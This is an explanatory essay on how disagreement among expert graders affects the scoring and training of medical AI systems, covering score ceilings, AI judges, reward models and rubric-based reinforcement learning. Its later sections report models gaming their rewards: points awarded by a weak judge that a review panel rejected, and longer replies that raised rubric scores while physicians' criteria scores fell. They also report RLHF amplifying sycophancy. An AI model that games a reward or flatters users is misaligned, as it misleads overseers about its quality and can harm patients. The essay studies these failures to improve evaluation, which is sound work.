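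Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions uncertain, either because experts could not agree or because the questions required outside references or specialist knowledge that their reviewers lacked. They concentrated their repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in the humanities and engineering remained uncertain by default. A developer who counted all 689 as contested would therefore include some that only lacked qualified reviewers. The benchmark's organizers have invited the public to report errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will update regularly.

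Ordinary exams contain errors too. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on existing statistics exams. Before scoring, the researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam, and none in two other exams. One of the wrong keys listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order. Most of the other questions that the models failed were difficult or depended on an image, so replacing all of their keys with the models' answers would have made the exams worse.

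Developers can use the same method to check overseers' grades. Several models grade each output, and a person examines any overseer's grade that differs from nearly all of the models' grades. This takes little work and finds slips quickly, but it misses any mistake that the models also make, so people still need to check a random sample of the undisputed grades.

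## What a disagreement rate implies for scoring a model

Developers often know how frequently their graders disagree but not why. Suppose a developer scores a model by how often it gives the same yes-or-no answer as a randomly chosen grader. Suppose also that any two graders disagree 22.5 percent of the time, about as often as HealthBench's physicians did. The highest score any model could reach might be 87 percent or 78 percent, depending on why the graders disagree.

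### Two explanations for one rate

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common, that graders are equally accurate on both, and that they answer independently of one another.

One explanation is that every case has a true answer and all the disagreement is error. Let e be the chance that a grader is wrong. Two graders disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

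2e(1 − e) = 0.225

e = (1 − √0.55) / 2 = 0.129

Each grader is therefore right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect model always gives the true answer, so it matches a random grader about 87 percent of the time.

The opposite explanation is that nobody makes mistakes but some cases are contested. All graders agree on 55 percent of cases. On the other 45 percent, half of all qualified graders would say yes and half would say no, so two graders chosen at random disagree on half of those cases, or 22.5 percent of the total. Whatever a model answers on a contested case, it matches only half the graders. Its best possible score is

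0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 77.5 percent

Real data usually contain both errors and contested cases, and the labels are seldom balanced. In HealthBench, 77 percent of the grades were "met", so a program that answered "met" to everything would match a random physician 77 percent of the time. A score close to 77.5 percent could therefore come from an excellent model or a useless one.

### How many graders it takes

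Adding a third grader does not help tell the explanations apart. Three yes-or-no answers are either all the same or split two against one, and in a split, two of the three pairs disagree. The share of cases that split is therefore always 1.5 times the disagreement rate between pairs. Here that share is 34 percent, so three graders are unanimous on 66 percent of cases under either explanation or any mixture of them.

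Having a fourth person grade each case does help distinguish error from legitimate disagreement. If all the disagreement is error, the graders split two-two in a fraction 6e²(1 − e)² of cases, where e is each grader's error rate. If 45 percent of cases are legitimately contested, the graders split two-two in 6/16 of those, or about 17 percent of all cases.

| Four graders' answers | All disagreement is error | 45% of cases are contested |
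|---|---|---|
| All agree | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Three against one | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| Two against two | 7.6% | 16.9% |

When four graders score each case, independent errors are spread evenly across cases and usually produce three-to-one splits. If the disagreement is instead concentrated in contested cases, two-to-two splits are more common. A developer needs four graders only for a random sample of cases to compare these explanations. In a sample of 200, the expected number of even splits is about 15 if the disagreement comes from independent errors and about 34 if it comes from contested cases, a difference that chance would seldom hide.

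Many even splits do not prove that competent experts hold opposing views, because the same pattern would appear if 45 percent of cases had a true answer but were so hard that graders were guessing. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this ambiguity with posts that may break a forum's rules. If 90 percent of raters object to one post and 60 percent to another, the first may be a worse violation, or both may be violations and the second harder to spot. More raters would measure both percentages more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. Having the same people grade the same items again would help, since people who guessed will often change their answers.

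Comparing two similar models takes many more ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) estimated how many using simulated data. With 1,000 items, at least 25 people had to rate each item before the difference between two models became statistically significant on mean absolute error, a common measure. For a measure that counts which model wins on each item, the same total number of ratings worked better when spread over more items.

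Those numbers may be too low, because each rater brings their own habits to every item they rate. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Few developers could pay for 100 physicians per reply. They can more easily afford to look for large differences between models, and they can say when a difference is too small for their data to detect.

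### The highest score a model can reach

On any one case, the best a model can do is give the answer that most graders would give. Its highest possible score is therefore the average share of graders who support the more popular answer. If two graders disagree at a rate d, that ceiling lies somewhere between

1 − d and ½ (1 + √(1 − 2d))

The two explanations above are the extremes of this range.

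| Disagreement between two graders | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 22.5% | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.4% |

The ceiling applies to a model that gives one answer per case. A model that predicted each grader's answer could exceed it, if graders' views were stable enough to predict.

Developers often report that a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another, which here would mean a score of 77.5 percent. If all the disagreement is error, and the model's errors are independent of the graders', such a model is wrong on 13 percent of cases. If all the disagreement instead comes from evenly contested cases, which would make up 45 percent of the total, the model has answered as well as any model could. A score of 83 percent from a large sample would be more informative, because it would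 rule out this second explanation.

Resnick and colleagues suggest converting a model's score into a "rater equivalence," the number of graders whose combined judgment would score as well as the model does. If all the disagreement is error, one grader matches another 77.5 percent of the time, a majority of three matches a further grader 83.7 percent of the time, and a majority of five does so 85.8 percent of the time. A model that scores 83 percent then has a rater equivalence of nearly three. If the disagreement comes from evenly contested cases, a panel of any size scores 77.5 percent, so the developer cannot convert a score into a number of graders.

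Some researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling. In this example, a model that scores 75 percent reaches 97 percent of the lowest possible ceiling but only 86 percent of the highest. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that raw disagreement includes annotators' mistakes and so overstates how ambiguous the items are. It proposes that researchers commit in advance to claiming that a model reaches a given share of the ceiling only if the claim holds under the most conservative estimate, and to reporting a range otherwise.

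A low ceiling also narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference by majority vote, and three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same images. The table shows how often the readers were right about whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

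| How the five radiologists voted | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists led the model by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays and by 5 on the most divided ones. A test made up mostly of divided cases would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist. The mix of cases also affected comparisons between models. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 cases but did worse on the unanimous ones.

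Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases in each. One of their own examples shows why the counts matter. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall and radiologists 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive readings that are right. On the unanimous X-rays, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. Only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a handful of readings produced what looks like a failure hidden by the overall score.

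### Scoring against an uncertain reference

Suppose that all disagreement is error, at the rate calculated above, and a model is right on 90 percent of cases. If its mistakes are independent of the graders', the same model scores 80 percent against one grader, 86 percent against a majority of three and 89 percent against a majority of five. If the disagreement comes from evenly contested cases instead, a larger panel doesn't help. The reference is irreproducible on those cases, meaning that a second, equally qualified panel would have given different answers, because its majority would be as likely to fall on either side of each case.

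Human labels can also make a model look better than it is. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 900 of 1,000 labels are correct, so a perfect model matches 900 labels. A model that repeats all 100 of the labelers' mistakes and adds 100 of its own also matches 900, but it is right on only 800 items. An evaluator can't tell the two models apart by their scores without knowing how their mistakes relate to the labelers'.

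People who label the same images that a model reads will tend to miss the same hidden disease, so scoring the model against their labels won't count those misses as errors. Dental X-rays may provide a real case. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* compares two evaluations of one commercial family of AI software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. The software found 92.3 percent of the affected teeth when the reference was two people reading the same X-rays. It found only 47.9 percent, and clinicians 65.3 percent, when the reference was a three-dimensional scan, which can reveal disease that a flat X-ray hides. The evaluations also differed in their patients and size, with only 60 teeth in the first, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.

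Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) argue in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that a reference standard must be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a substitute that correlates highly with patients' outcomes. Researchers who have neither can still compare a model with experts, but should report "agreement" rather than "accuracy", "sensitivity" or "specificity". By this rule, a developer whose chatbot matches physicians' grades on 80 percent of replies should not call it 80 percent accurate.

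When no objective answer exists, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. If 60 percent of physicians approve of a reply's tone, a model that also approves gets 0.6 of a point. Scoring it against the majority vote of a very large panel would give it the full point and ignore the other 40 percent. Averaging also penalizes a model more for missing a problem that 90 percent of raters object to than for missing one that 60 percent object to.

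Resnick and colleagues prove that when an objective answer exists but nobody has it, no panel size is sure to rank two models correctly. They consider this situation uncommon, partly because obvious mistakes usually do more harm than borderline ones. Medical advice seems to be an exception, because an overdose harms a child just as much if most physicians would have missed it, and the developer may never learn what happened to the child. For criteria like this, paying to check the facts is likely to improve the score's accuracy more than paying for extra votes.

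*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to include doubt about the reference in a model's score. Dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for photographs of skin problems, out of 419 conditions. The usual method gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the rankings, scored each model against the most probable condition in every set, and averaged the results.

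In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma as a possibility and four listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. Either could come out as the leading condition. One diagnostic model's top three included hemangioma but not melanoma, so the usual method would give it full credit or none, depending on which condition came first. Under one of the two statistical models that Stutz and colleagues tried, this diagnostic model's top three included the leading condition 70 percent of the time. A second diagnostic model, which listed both conditions, scored 100 percent.

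The leading condition was seriously in doubt for at least a quarter of the photographs. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set of probabilities used, enough to reverse a close comparison. When the models also had to identify the dermatologists' second and third choices, their scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish doubt caused by too few or unreliable opinions from doubt that remains because the photograph fits several conditions. More dermatologists would reduce only the first kind. The method doesn't separate the two cleanly, and its results depend strongly on how far the analyst chooses to trust the dermatologists. An even split between melanoma and hemangioma doesn't make both diagnoses right. The patient has one lesion, which a biopsy could identify, and the averaged score is useful until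 someone does the biopsy.

### Checking an AI judge one criterion at a time

An AI judge needs the same scrutiny as the model it grades. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another on 55 to 75 percent of grades, depending on the subject, and its AI judge agreed with them at about the same rate. This similarity is reassuring about the judge's typical grades, but it does not show that the judge catches dangerous replies.

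Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which a judge checks 100 clinical notes for one fault, a missing emergency instruction. In both columns below, the judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones.

| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 5 of 50 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
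| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

When unsafe notes are rare, a judge can agree with clinicians 90 percent of the time and still miss every unsafe note. Five unsafe notes are also too few for a good test, because a judge that caught all five might miss about half of such notes in the long run. Developers should therefore add more notes with known failures and report the results on those separately, since the extra failures change the overall agreement rate.

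Real judges have had similar problems. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of software that advises on children's care, in which AI judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. When asked to pass or fail the answers instead, the judges passed 89 to 100 percent of those the physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, rewording only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent, so a developer who edits a judge's prompt after validating it has to validate the judge again.

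The remedy, as Abou Mrad and colleagues propose, is to score factual criteria separately from those on which clinicians can defensibly disagree. For factual criteria, the developer reports what share of the failures the judge caught and how many good notes it wrongly flagged. For the others, the judge's grades only have to fall within the range of the clinicians' grades.

For yes-or-no grades, staying within the range is an easy test. The judge can fail only when all the clinicians agree, because if even one dissents, both answers are within the range. Adding clinicians creates more splits, which makes the test even easier. This would be a serious problem if a factual criterion ended up in this group by mistake. Five graders who are each right 87 percent of the time agree unanimously on only half of cases, so the judge could answer the other half at random without penalty, even though every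 case has a right answer.

The developer should therefore fix the number of clinicians in advance and report the judge's results on unanimous and split cases separately. For split cases, the more useful result is which clinicians the judge agrees with. A judge that agrees with the stricter clinicians 90 percent of the time applies a standard of its own, and users of its scores need to know that. Some criteria also need to be divided before anyone can sort them. For example, "Gives safe dosing advice" combines the question of which dose is correct with the question of whether a chatbot should give doses at all.

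The form of the question can also create disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to choose one. Suppose physicians and a judge all think that either a pass or a fail would be reasonable for each of 100 replies. If the physicians fail replies when in doubt and the judge passes them, they will disagree on all 100 despite holding the same view.

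Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. Raters can also select an answer carelessly, so Guerdan and colleagues model lapses of attention separately from real differences in interpretation.

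Abou Mrad and colleagues also ask developers to report whether a different defensible set of labels would change their conclusions. Suppose two judges grade 1,000 replies. The correct grade is settled for 900 of them, but physicians disagree about the other 100. A lenient camp would pass all 100, and a strict camp would fail them all. Judge A correctly grades 828 of the settled replies and passes all the contested ones. Judge B correctly grades 810 of the settled replies and fails all the contested ones.

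| | Settled replies | All replies, lenient standard | All replies, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 92% | 92.8% | 82.8% |
| Judge B | 90% | 81.0% | 91.0% |

Judge A does slightly better where there is a right answer. On the full set, either judge can score about ten points higher than the other, depending on whose standard the developer adopts. If the developer published only one overall score, readers would mistake the choice of standard for a difference in the judges' ability.

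## What disagreement does to training

A score can mislead readers if it doesn't show whose standard it reflects. Training a model on the same grades also changes the replies that patients receive. The problem starts with the formula that most reward models use to turn experts' comparisons into scores.

### One score gap, two causes

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each reply a score, r. It assumes that the chance of an expert preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

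P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training looks for the scores that best fit the experts' choices. If many experts compare the same two replies, the gap settles at

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose response A tells a man with chest tightness to see a doctor the same day, response B lays out his options, and physicians choose A in 70 percent of comparisons. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two responses' rewards. It learns the same gap whether every physician prefers A but 30 percent of the labels are slips, or nobody slips and 30 percent of the physicians firmly believe that the patient should decide.

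| | 30% of labels are slips | 30% of physicians firmly prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two physicians disagree | 42% | 42% |
| One physician, asked twice, disagrees with herself | 42% | 0% |
| Share for B among answers that physicians repeat | 16% | 30% |

The developer should remove labels that are slips, since nobody would defend them. Removing the minority's labels is a decision about how the chatbot should treat patients, so the developer should make it openly. The developer could also train the chatbot to follow whichever standard a hospital selects.

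The last two rows of the table require physicians to judge the same pair twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proposes repeats for this purpose, and also letting people abstain. A physician who sees no difference between A and B but has to choose one may answer at random, which looks like a slip even though she read both replies carefully.

Asking for the best of three replies can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that comparing pairs cannot reveal how people's preferences for different replies are correlated. Suppose two replies give the same firm instruction in different words, and a third lays out options. Half of physicians want firmness and half want options. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if they all chose at random. But when they pick the best of three, the reply with options wins half the time, rather than the third expected from random choice.

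### Random error and shared error

Random slips are the easier problem. If every physician prefers reply A to reply B and 30 percent of labels are slips, B will win a majority of 11 labels about 8 percent of the time, but almost never a majority of 101. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general result. If the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every reply, then under mild conditions and with unlimited data, training ranks the replies by their average value to the people judging them, although the slips shrink the gaps between scores.

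More data does not help when experts make the same mistake. Suppose 60 percent of physicians learned the wrong maximum dose of a drug and prefer the reply that contains it. The wrong reply then scores 0.41 points higher, and more labels from the same physicians only make that figure more precise.

The next stage of training then magnifies the gap. Developers usually penalize the system for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the result is

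new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the system originally gave the right and wrong doses equally often, a β of 1 makes it give the wrong dose 60 percent of the time, matching the physicians. A β of 0.1 raises that to 98 percent. Direct preference optimization aims for the same result from the same formula, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

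This also hurts experts who hold a legitimate minority view. At a β of 0.1, the 70–30 split over chest tightness becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives the reply the minority prefers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. It finds that the amplification remains even with infinite data for the reward model and perfect optimization, so the cause is in the preferences themselves, not in a shortage of labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result: whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on whether the original system's replies that agree with the user tend to get a higher learned reward. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the average scores of replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief and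 replies that correct it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that a change in raters' state can bias a reward model in a similar way. This complicates treating occasion noise as random. If physicians grade at the end of long shifts and tend to prefer short replies when tired, their lapses all favor brevity, and collecting more grades at the same hour would not cancel them out.

### Removing or discounting unreliable labels

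Some training methods build in an assumed slip rate. In the simplest version, every label has the same chance ε of being the reverse of what the expert meant:

observed share for A = (1 − ε) × true share + ε × (1 − true share)

If 70 percent of physicians' labels favor one answer, correcting for an assumed slip rate of 10 percent raises that share to 75 percent, and correcting for 30 percent raises it to 100 percent. The second correction is right if 30 percent of the labels are slips, but if 30 percent of physicians hold another view, it removes their view from the data.

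Other methods use a second model or a set of trusted answers to find and replace suspicious labels. They have the same weakness, because a minority's considered label can look as improbable as a slip. Keeping only the answers that a physician gives twice is less likely to discard minority labels, as the table shows, but it doubles the grading work and doesn't remove mistakes that physicians repeat. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to decide how subjective a task is before choosing how to treat disagreement, though a single reply may need a separate decision for each criterion.

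Instead of judging labels one at a time, a developer can estimate how far to trust each annotator. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this while training the model. For a question with K possible answers, they assume

P(annotator i gives label y) = wᵢ × P(model gives y) + (1 − wᵢ) / K

The method gives each annotator a weight. An annotator with a weight of 1 follows the model's distribution of answers, and one with a weight of 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and the weights together, so labels from apparent guessers gradually lose influence. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, the method works even if each item has only one label.

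The researchers tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. They used only labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With all these labels, ordinary training reached 84.6 percent accuracy, majority voting 84.9 percent, Dawid-Skene 91.6 percent and REALM 93.5 percent. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4 percent and ordinary training 84.7 percent. This selection of workers favored REALM, and on a dataset labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM brought no real benefit. A panel of qualified physicians probably resembles those raters more than it resembles the crowd workers.

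The weights are also unreliable for yes-or-no questions. In a simulation with two possible answers, REALM estimated a weight of 0.28 for an annotator who was right 90 percent of the time, an accuracy that corresponds to a weight of 0.8 if the model is always right. REALM still ranked the annotators correctly and improved the model's accuracy, but a developer should not treat such a weight as a measure of a physician's competence.

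A sound minority can fare much worse. The seven physicians described earlier split five to two over replies that lay out options without recommending one. On those replies alone, the formula fits best when the five have a weight of 1 and the two have a weight of 0, so training treats the two physicians' ratings as random. If such replies were only a tenth of a varied batch, and the model could recognize them, the best fit would keep everyone's full weight and have the model predict a five-to-two split. But Ghiasvand and colleagues also offer a version of the formula with a separate weight for each task. If a developer treated each criterion as a task, the two physicians would get a weight of 0 on the criterion where they disagree with the other five.

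Ghiasvand and colleagues explicitly aim to recover a single reference answer, which they distinguish from work that preserves disagreement. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to do both. Their statistical model uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct answers better than traditional methods. The model depends on the developer recording the right groups. If the developer records only specialty, the model could keep a disagreement between cardiologists and family doctors, but it could also keep a mistake that all the cardiologists share. It could wrongly remove a disagreement between two schools of thought within cardiology as noise.

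### Modeling each expert

A developer can also wait until after training to choose between standards. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment for toxicity. The user then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men with a given mix of political views. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict.

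On 5,000 comments not seen in training, jury learning's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version given only annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators. The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12 points, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

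Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries of twelve. Their juries were more diverse than the original pool of annotators and changed 14 percent of the classifications. Whoever picks the jury still decides which view prevails, but other people can see the choice and dispute it. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one of the twelve physicians would turn a pass into a fail, the developer should probably treat the reply as contested.

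Jury learning predicts what people would say, including their mistakes. Random slips are hard to predict and mostly average out, but if a physician always overlooks the end of a long reply, the simulation of that physician will reproduce the error. Developers therefore need to correct factual errors before they model the experts. The method also needs many labels from each person or from similar people. The toxicity data came from thousands of annotators, and nobody has shown that the method works as well with labels from only three psychiatrists.

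### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues study what happens when the developer does not know who gave each label. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, values and momentary lapses. They prove that ordinary training with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies.

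This rule can produce surprising winners. Suppose answer A gives a firm instruction, answer B lays out the options clearly, and answer C lays them out badly. Sixty percent of physicians rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

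B gets the highest reward, although most physicians prefer A. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. Whether a minority view wins can therefore depend on which other replies were in the dataset. The rule also gives physicians a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

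Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 70 percent of physicians think an extra warning makes a reply 1 point worse, and 30 percent think it makes the reply 10 points better. On average the warning adds 2.3 points, but it loses 70 percent of comparisons, so training removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to account for intensity has to ask about it, and then decide whether the people with the strongest feelings should count for more.

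Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of scores for each reply. In one version it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that someone prefers A to B becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply.

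The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They hid which instruction applied. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness half. This fell to 53% for the combined data, so the method had detected the hidden difference in instructions.

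They also scored each reply at the 1st percentile of its range, to penalize replies that some people might strongly object to. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25 percent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy at picking the more helpful reply on harmless prompts fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

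Cautious scoring suits criteria on which a minority may have seen a real danger, but it works badly for differences of style or philosophy because it favors replies that nobody minds. A firm reply with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a cautious score of 1.3, while a vague reply with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 3.8. Scoring mistakes also widen the spread just as differences in values do, so we can't identify the cause from the spread alone.

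### Higher rubric scores, worse replies

In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks each criterion and the system learns to maximize its score. Any fault in the rubric or the judge is therefore a shared error that affects every reply. Two recent studies of medical training measured the consequences.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 12,519 medical prompts. A panel of three stronger AI models checked the training judge's decisions. When the training judge was weak, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of newly awarded points early in training and 65 percent by the end. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

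A stronger judge reduced this problem but exposed another. The panel preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The judge was applying the rubric fairly well, but the rubric rewarded the wrong thing. About 90 percent of its weight went to including something in the reply, and only 9 percent to avoiding errors and other faults.

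Replacing the judge or adding more judges may not solve the first problem either. The weak judge wrongly awarded about seven times as many points as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both gave full credit to replies that met only half of a two-part criterion. More worryingly, Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a finding that eight designs of AI judge could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Training a system with such judges would do little to discourage it from leaving the fact out.

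*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that adding up points can do harm even when each criterion is reasonable. Training another small model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the usual measure of success, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

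Adding up points explains the loss. If ten criteria are worth a point each, a reply that omits the instruction to call an ambulance but meets seven easier criteria scores higher than one that includes it and meets four others. Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not undo the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that a reply earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group, recovered a third of it. The full method also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, even though it improved the rubric score more than ordinary training did.

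*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a larger improvement from rewarding precision as well as coverage. When judges compared replies on a medical test set without a rubric, its model won 68.0 percent of comparisons, up from 10.6 percent under ordinary rubric training. All three studies relied on AI judges for their main results, so they do not show how clinicians would rate the replies or whether the replies would harm patients. The reversals are still good evidence against using the training score as proof of improvement.

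Choosing prompts by the judge's scores can cause a milder version of the same problem, even without training. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who do not know which version wrote each reply. But assessors who share the original graders' mistakes will still approve of a change that made those mistakes more common.

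### Repairing the question

Preventing disagreement often takes less work than modeling it. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. A developer could test whether supplying the missing facts reduces disagreement by adding them to a random half of a batch. About 110 replies in each half would usually be enough to detect a drop in disagreement from 28 to 13 percent.

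Unclear instructions need rewriting, and disagreement can show where. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with a project that classifies what tutors do in online lessons. Two experts had spent six months improving its codebook, the written rules for assigning labels. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement about each remark as

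D = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ n

where pₖ is the share of models choosing label k and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

The researchers then tried three ways of using experts' time on the disputed labels and remarks. Each time, a language model helped revise the codebook. Afterward, language models applied each codebook to remarks the experts had already labeled.

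| Codebook | Models' agreement with experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' own, after six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts labeled disputed remarks and explained why | 64.9% |

The explanations took the experts only a few extra hours. They probably helped because a language model can detect that a boundary is unclear but cannot determine which side the experts would choose. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert labels did worse than the original codebook.

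The models were scored against the experts' consensus, so the results show how well they followed that group's decisions, not whether other experts would accept them. Even with the best codebook, more than a third of the models' labels differed from the experts'. Because the method reviews only disputed cases, it will miss a rule that all the models misread in the same way, so experts should label some undisputed cases too.

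The same procedure could improve a rubric for grading medical replies, using disagreements between physicians as well as between models. If physicians disagree about whether a reply to the man with chest tightness is "safe", their reasons may show that some were grading the ambulance instruction and others the two-day wait for an appointment. The developer can then split these into separate criteria. A rule requiring same-day care would determine the grades without resolving the physicians' disagreement, so the developer should keep the earlier grades in case someone later wants to train on the other standard.

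Rubrics also need rechecking as systems change. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists' scores for boundaries differed from the average by 0.92 points on GPT-5's replies and 0.76 on Grok-4's. Training changes a chatbot's replies, so experts may disagree about issues in a new version's replies that didn't come up in the old one's. Before reusing old grades or an old rubric, a developer should have several experts independently grade a sample of the new replies.
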